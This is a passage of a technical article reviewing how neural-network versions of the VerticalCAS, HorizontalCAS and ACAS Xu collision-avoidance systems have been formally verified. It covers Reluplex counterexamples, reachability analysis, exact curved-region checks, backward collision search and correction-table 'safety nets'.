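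The policy may be partly responsible for the unsafe advisories, because it was not designed to rule out every possible NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that the decision process weighs the risk of an NMAC against the penalty for alerting the pilot, while a formal check fails if any NMAC is possible, however improbable. A late alert can therefore have the best score in the table and still fail the check. COC is particularly prone to failing because it leaves the pilot free to accelerate towards the intruder during the next second.

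The other counterexample occurs where the network switches between CL1500 and DES1500, a descent at 1,500 ft/min. A climb is unsafeable if the intruder is somewhat above the ownship, and a descent is unsafeable if it is somewhat below. With plenty of time left, a gap separates these two unsafeable regions. Either advisory is safeable in the gap, so the network can switch anywhere inside it. As τ falls, the gap narrows until the regions meet at a single point. The network's boundary between climb and descent has to pass exactly through that point, and no other advisory is safeable around it.

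A trained network only approximates the table, so its boundary will be slightly off and Reluplex will find a counterexample. The climb-rate bands make the requirement harder to satisfy. All climb rates in a band share one meeting point, so the network would have to switch at the same altitude throughout the band and then jump to a different altitude for the next band.

Such a counterexample can represent little danger. For a level ownship and a level intruder, the meeting point is at equal altitude, roughly 5 s before the intruder arrives (again a calculation that is not in the paper). Suppose the network switches from climb to descent when the intruder is 1 ft above the ownship instead of level with it. Then, in a region of states 1 ft high and less than a tenth of a second long, the network advises a climb although only a descent is safeable. If the pilot complies as weakly as the advisory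 allows and the system then strengthens the climb, the ownship still passes at least 98 ft above the intruder, but the check fails because it requires 100 ft.

The paper reports that many counterexamples occur at boundaries between advisories, but gives no number. Of the 3,957 counterexamples, 2,605 are COC outputs, so at most 1,352 can involve a network that climbs where it should descend or the reverse, and some of those may also come from slightly misplaced boundaries. The search shows that these networks fail the safeable test, but the total gives little indication of how many failures are serious.

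### Safeable2

Julian and colleagues concluded that their requirement was too strict for any neural network, so they proposed safeable2, a region where at least two advisories are safeable. Near a switch from climb to descent, both advisories would be acceptable, and the network could switch anywhere within a small area. The check would exclude the narrow zone around the hopeless states where only one advisory is safeable and where many of the counterexamples occur.

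This could remove spurious failures, but it also weakens the safety argument. A safeable advisory guarantees that at least one safeable advisory exists a second later, but not that two do. An encounter could therefore move from a state that the new check covers into the zone it leaves out, where the network could choose wrongly. Closing this gap would require showing that the network's advice always leads to another state with two safeable options, or checking the narrow zone in some other way. Julian and colleagues said they were still exploring safeable2 and left its implications for safety open.

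They do not seem to have published any results with it, though Julian's 2020 thesis may contain some. The December 2019 follow-up by Julian and Kochenderfer covers the search for unsafeable advisories in one sentence, does not pursue safeable2, and uses a different method to prove safety.

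## Later evidence: whole encounters and exact curved regions

The 2019 search counts an unsafe advisory even if no encounter leads to the state where the network gives it. In their December 2019 follow-up, Julian and Kochenderfer instead worked out which states an encounter can reach when the ownship follows the networks, and checked whether any of them is an NMAC.

### Following every encounter forward

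They divided the possible states into small boxes, or cells, each covering a narrow range of relative altitude, ownship climb rate and τ. The analysis, known as reachability analysis, has four steps:

1. For every cell, a verification program called ReluVal determines which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it.
2. The set of reachable cells begins as all cells at τ = 40 s, when the system starts to alert.
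3. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, the equations of motion give a range of altitudes and climb rates one second later. Every cell that overlaps this range joins the next set.
4. Step 3 repeats until the set contains an NMAC or stops changing.

At every step, Julian and Kochenderfer also added the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, because an intruder can arrive from above or below with less than 40 s left. They continued past τ = 0 because the aircraft may never regain horizontal separation. For VerticalCAS, the set stopped changing 29 s after τ = 0, so it also covers all later times.

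The method over-approximates the reachable set, so an NMAC in the set may be there only because the cells are too coarse. If a cell lies across the boundary between "climb" and "descend", the analysis allows both advisories from every point in it. If a range touches one corner of a cell, the analysis treats the whole cell as reachable.

VerticalCAS needed 653,600 cells, and ReluVal took 5.54 CPU-hours to find the possible advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer trained new, smaller networks for this study, with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs each. They considered only intruders in level flight.

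Julian and Kochenderfer also had to restrict the pilot's acceleration, because a proof has to cover every permitted response. The model used to compute the table lets a pilot under COC ("clear of conflict") accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction. They began with a limit of 3 ft/s² under COC, exactly 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb or descent, and 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one. They then loosened all these limits together.

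The networks remained provably safe when the limits were loosened by up to 5 ft/s². At 5 ft/s², the aircraft were at least 101 ft apart vertically when the intruder arrived, 1 ft more than required. At 6 ft/s², the guaranteed separation dropped to 12 ft and the proof failed.

A pilot delay of three seconds made NMACs reachable even with the original limits. For example, the network may advise a descent when the intruder is just above the ownship. If the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb, the ownship passes above the intruder, and the network reverses its advice to a climb. By the time the pilot begins the descent, it is the wrong manoeuvre, and the cycle can repeat. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal and keeps the previous advisory in force. With this rule, the analysis found no reachable NMAC.

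They also proved that HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns, is safe for one pair of aircraft speeds and precise turn rates. When they let the turn rates vary slightly more, a near midair collision became possible. Retraining the networks to alert more readily removed that possibility.

Cell size can determine whether the method proves a system safe. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, applied the same method to prototype turning networks for small drones. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million smaller cells it proved that the same networks keep the aircraft at least 1,000 ft apart horizontally, assuming fixed speeds, exact turns and an intruder that flies straight. Under the same conditions, the method could guarantee only 781 ft for the original table,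 so compressing a table into a network does not necessarily make the system harder to prove safe.

### Curved borders without approximation

In 2024 Teuber and colleagues returned to checking single decisions, but without relying on linear approximations. They started from Jeannin's proof, which allows the system to choose any advisory that satisfies a formula. A tool called ModelPlex converts the proved model into a condition that defines which advisories are permitted in a given state. Their method then searches for a state covered by the proof in which the network gives an advisory that is not permitted. If no such state exists, the theorem applies to the network, and its guarantee has no time limit.

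The condition contains curves and many alternatives, so ordinary network verifiers cannot handle it. N³V, a program by Teuber and colleagues, first encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the simplified problem to an existing verifier. When the verifier finds a violation, it returns a region of inputs in which every ReLU stays in the same mode. The network is linear throughout that region, so N³V can replace it with a short linear formula and test the original curved condition exactly. N³V discards any violation that exists only in the gap between line and curve, so the straight lines speed up the search without affecting the verdict.

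Teuber and colleagues used this program on eight VerticalCAS networks of the 2019 size. They covered level-flying intruders over the full range of altitudes and ownship climb rates, with τ from 6 to 40 s. They ignored COC outputs and did not test the network for previous advisory COC.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | safe | none | 0.35 |
| DND | safe | none | 0.28 |
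| DES1500 | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| CL1500 | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| SDES1500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| SCL1500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| SDES2500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| SCL2500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

These regions are pieces of the input space, so their number is not comparable to the 3,957 slices in which Reluplex found a violation. Together they show everywhere the networks break the condition, whereas Reluplex returned single points.

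In one published example, the previous advisory is CL1500, a climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then reverses to SDES1500, a strengthened descent at the same rate, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues describe the NMAC as avoidable. Most of their other examples are also reversals, such as a strong descent straight after a strengthened climb.

The two "safe" verdicts cover only the decision that comes directly after "do not climb" (DNC) or "do not descend" (DND). If that decision is CL1500, the system uses the CL1500 network a second later, and that network is unsafe. Teuber and colleagues also partially searched cases with climbing and descending intruders, and found counterexamples for both DNC and DND.

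For advisories other than COC, Reluplex found 117 counterexamples after DNC and 200 after DND in 2019, but Teuber and colleagues later proved both cases safe. The difference is unexplained. Some of the counterexamples may be false ones caused by the bands of climb rates. Others may involve intruders that are not in level flight, or states outside the starting conditions of Jeannin's proof. Teuber and colleagues do not discuss the counterexamples individually.

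### When straight lines matter

For the DNC network, the straight-line approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and the proof succeeded only after the exact test removed them. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the 2019 linearization is insufficient to prove safety. In 2019, however, making the line segments sixteen times shorter left the number of counterexamples unchanged at 1,476.

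The two results are compatible because they concern different networks. Julian and colleagues varied the segments only for the network with previous advisory COC. If that network gives a forbidden advisory throughout much of a slice, moving the slice's border by a few feet does not change the count. The DNC network has no true violations against level intruders, so every hit there is false, and one false hit prevents a proof. A false hit can occur wherever the network's advisory changes very close to a curved border.

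The conclusion still goes a little beyond the experiment. Teuber and colleagues used a different program to draw their lines, at a coarse setting, and did not try the 2019 lines on the DNC network. Finer lines might have been enough for this network. But if refinement does not remove a hit, the 2019 method cannot tell whether the hit is real or false.

### Why one study proves safety and another finds danger

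The reachability study and the exact check both concern VerticalCAS and level intruders, but they differ in almost every other respect, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other.

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | five layers of 25 ReLUs | six layers of 45 ReLUs |
| States covered | those reachable from τ = 40 s, or from an intruder arriving from above or below | all states covered by Jeannin's proof |
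| Pilot's acceleration | a bounded range around 12.2 or 13.4 ft/s² | at least g/4 or g/3 (8.0 or 10.7 ft/s²) |
| COC | included, with limited acceleration | excluded |
| Result | safe within the stated limits | two networks safe, six unsafe |

Neither study checked the other's networks, and that alone removes the contradiction. A proof about one set of weights does not carry over to another, even if both sets approximate the same table.

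The pilot models also matter, though less than the starting accelerations suggest. With the limits loosened by 5 ft/s², the reachability study lets the pilot accelerate at anything from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s² in an ordinary climb, a range that includes the g/4 minimum in the exact check. The models may differ more in what the pilot does after reaching the advised speed. In the VerticalCAS model the pilot stops accelerating at that speed, whereas Jeannin's proof sets no upper limit on the climb.

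The reachability proof is stronger, however, in its treatment of COC. It includes COC, which makes the proof harder because the pilot may drift either way while the intruder approaches. About two thirds of the violations found in 2019 were COC outputs, and the exact check, which excludes COC, would have missed all of those COC violations.

The difference in which states are covered is probably as important as any of this. The exact check counts a bad reversal with a few seconds left as a violation, even if the network's earlier advice would have kept the ownship out of that situation. The reachability study excludes the same reversal if no encounter leads to it. Its result is therefore more relevant to a complete flight, provided the flight stays within the modelled limits. If a pilot responds late or the intruder manoeuvres, the ownship can enter a state that the proof does not cover, and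 the exact check is then more informative.

### Working backwards, and finding exact decision regions

The cell method can classify an NMAC as reachable when it is not. Bak and Tran avoided this problem in 2022 by starting from the collisions. They studied the 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks and made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, exact and immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

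They first rounded positions, speeds and headings to a limited set of values so that they could run the networks on every relevant input. From each possible NMAC, they calculated the states one second earlier and kept those in which the rounded system would give the advisory that leads to it. They repeated this until they ran out of earlier states or reached a starting position more than 60,760 ft away. They then replayed each complete path on the original networks without rounding. If the replay was safe, they made the rounding finer and tried again.

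This usually produced a real NMAC in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns the ownship back into that path. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce NMACs on average and still create some that would not have happened without it.

Random simulation rarely found such cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, an average of 17 ended in an NMAC. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. The fastest ownship in an NMAC in those simulations was flying at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found one at 964 ft/s.

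Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They also proved it safe, in about a minute, for the single pair of speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HorizontalCAS. Both proofs apply to the rounded system, not to the original networks. Since a system that is unsafe at many speeds can still be proved safe at one pair, a proof restricted to fixed speeds is weak evidence about the rest of the operating range.

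In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), Matoba and Fleuret proposed removing the cells from the forward analysis. They found that with 40 divisions along each of three dimensions, at least 5% of cells in a HorizontalCAS network contained more than one advisory. With 200 divisions the figure was still 1%, and such errors can accumulate at every time step.

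Matoba and Fleuret instead calculate the preimage of each advisory, the exact set of inputs for which the network gives it. They work backwards through the layers and split the set wherever a ReLU changes mode. For a ReLU network, the result is a collection of regions with flat sides, which one could move forward through the encounter in place of cells. But the number of regions can double with every ReLU. They demonstrated the calculation on a network with only 16 ReLUs and did not use it to prove a whole encounter safe.

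### Storing the network's mistakes

In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues took a different approach to VerticalCAS in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, storing corrections for the networks' mistakes. They trained nine new networks, each with five layers of 100 ReLUs, and compared their advice with the VerticalCAS table at every grid point, about 36.5 million in total. The networks agreed with the table at 97.77% of the points on average. A separate lookup table holds the correct advisory for each remaining point. The system checks this lookup table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

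The network and its list of corrections, together called a safety net, match the original table at every grid point. A worse network needs a longer list, but the match is still exact. The system rounds states between grid points to the nearest grid point, so the network only receives inputs that the developers have tested. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of the European aviation regulator's proposed requirements for learned systems without a separate proof about the network.

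The networks take up 1.44 MiB and the corrections 221.40 MiB, though Christensen and colleagues think a more compact format could reduce the corrections to about 20 MiB. They also trained the networks only to identify the best advisory and discarded the scores, which ACAS X uses to average over uncertain positions. Without the scores, a plain table with one byte per grid point would give the same advice in about 36 MB (a calculation not in the paper), so including a network saves memory only if the corrections can be stored more compactly.

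A safety net guarantees agreement with the table, so it also gives COC too late at every grid point where the table does. The other studies instead test whether the advice prevents an NMAC.
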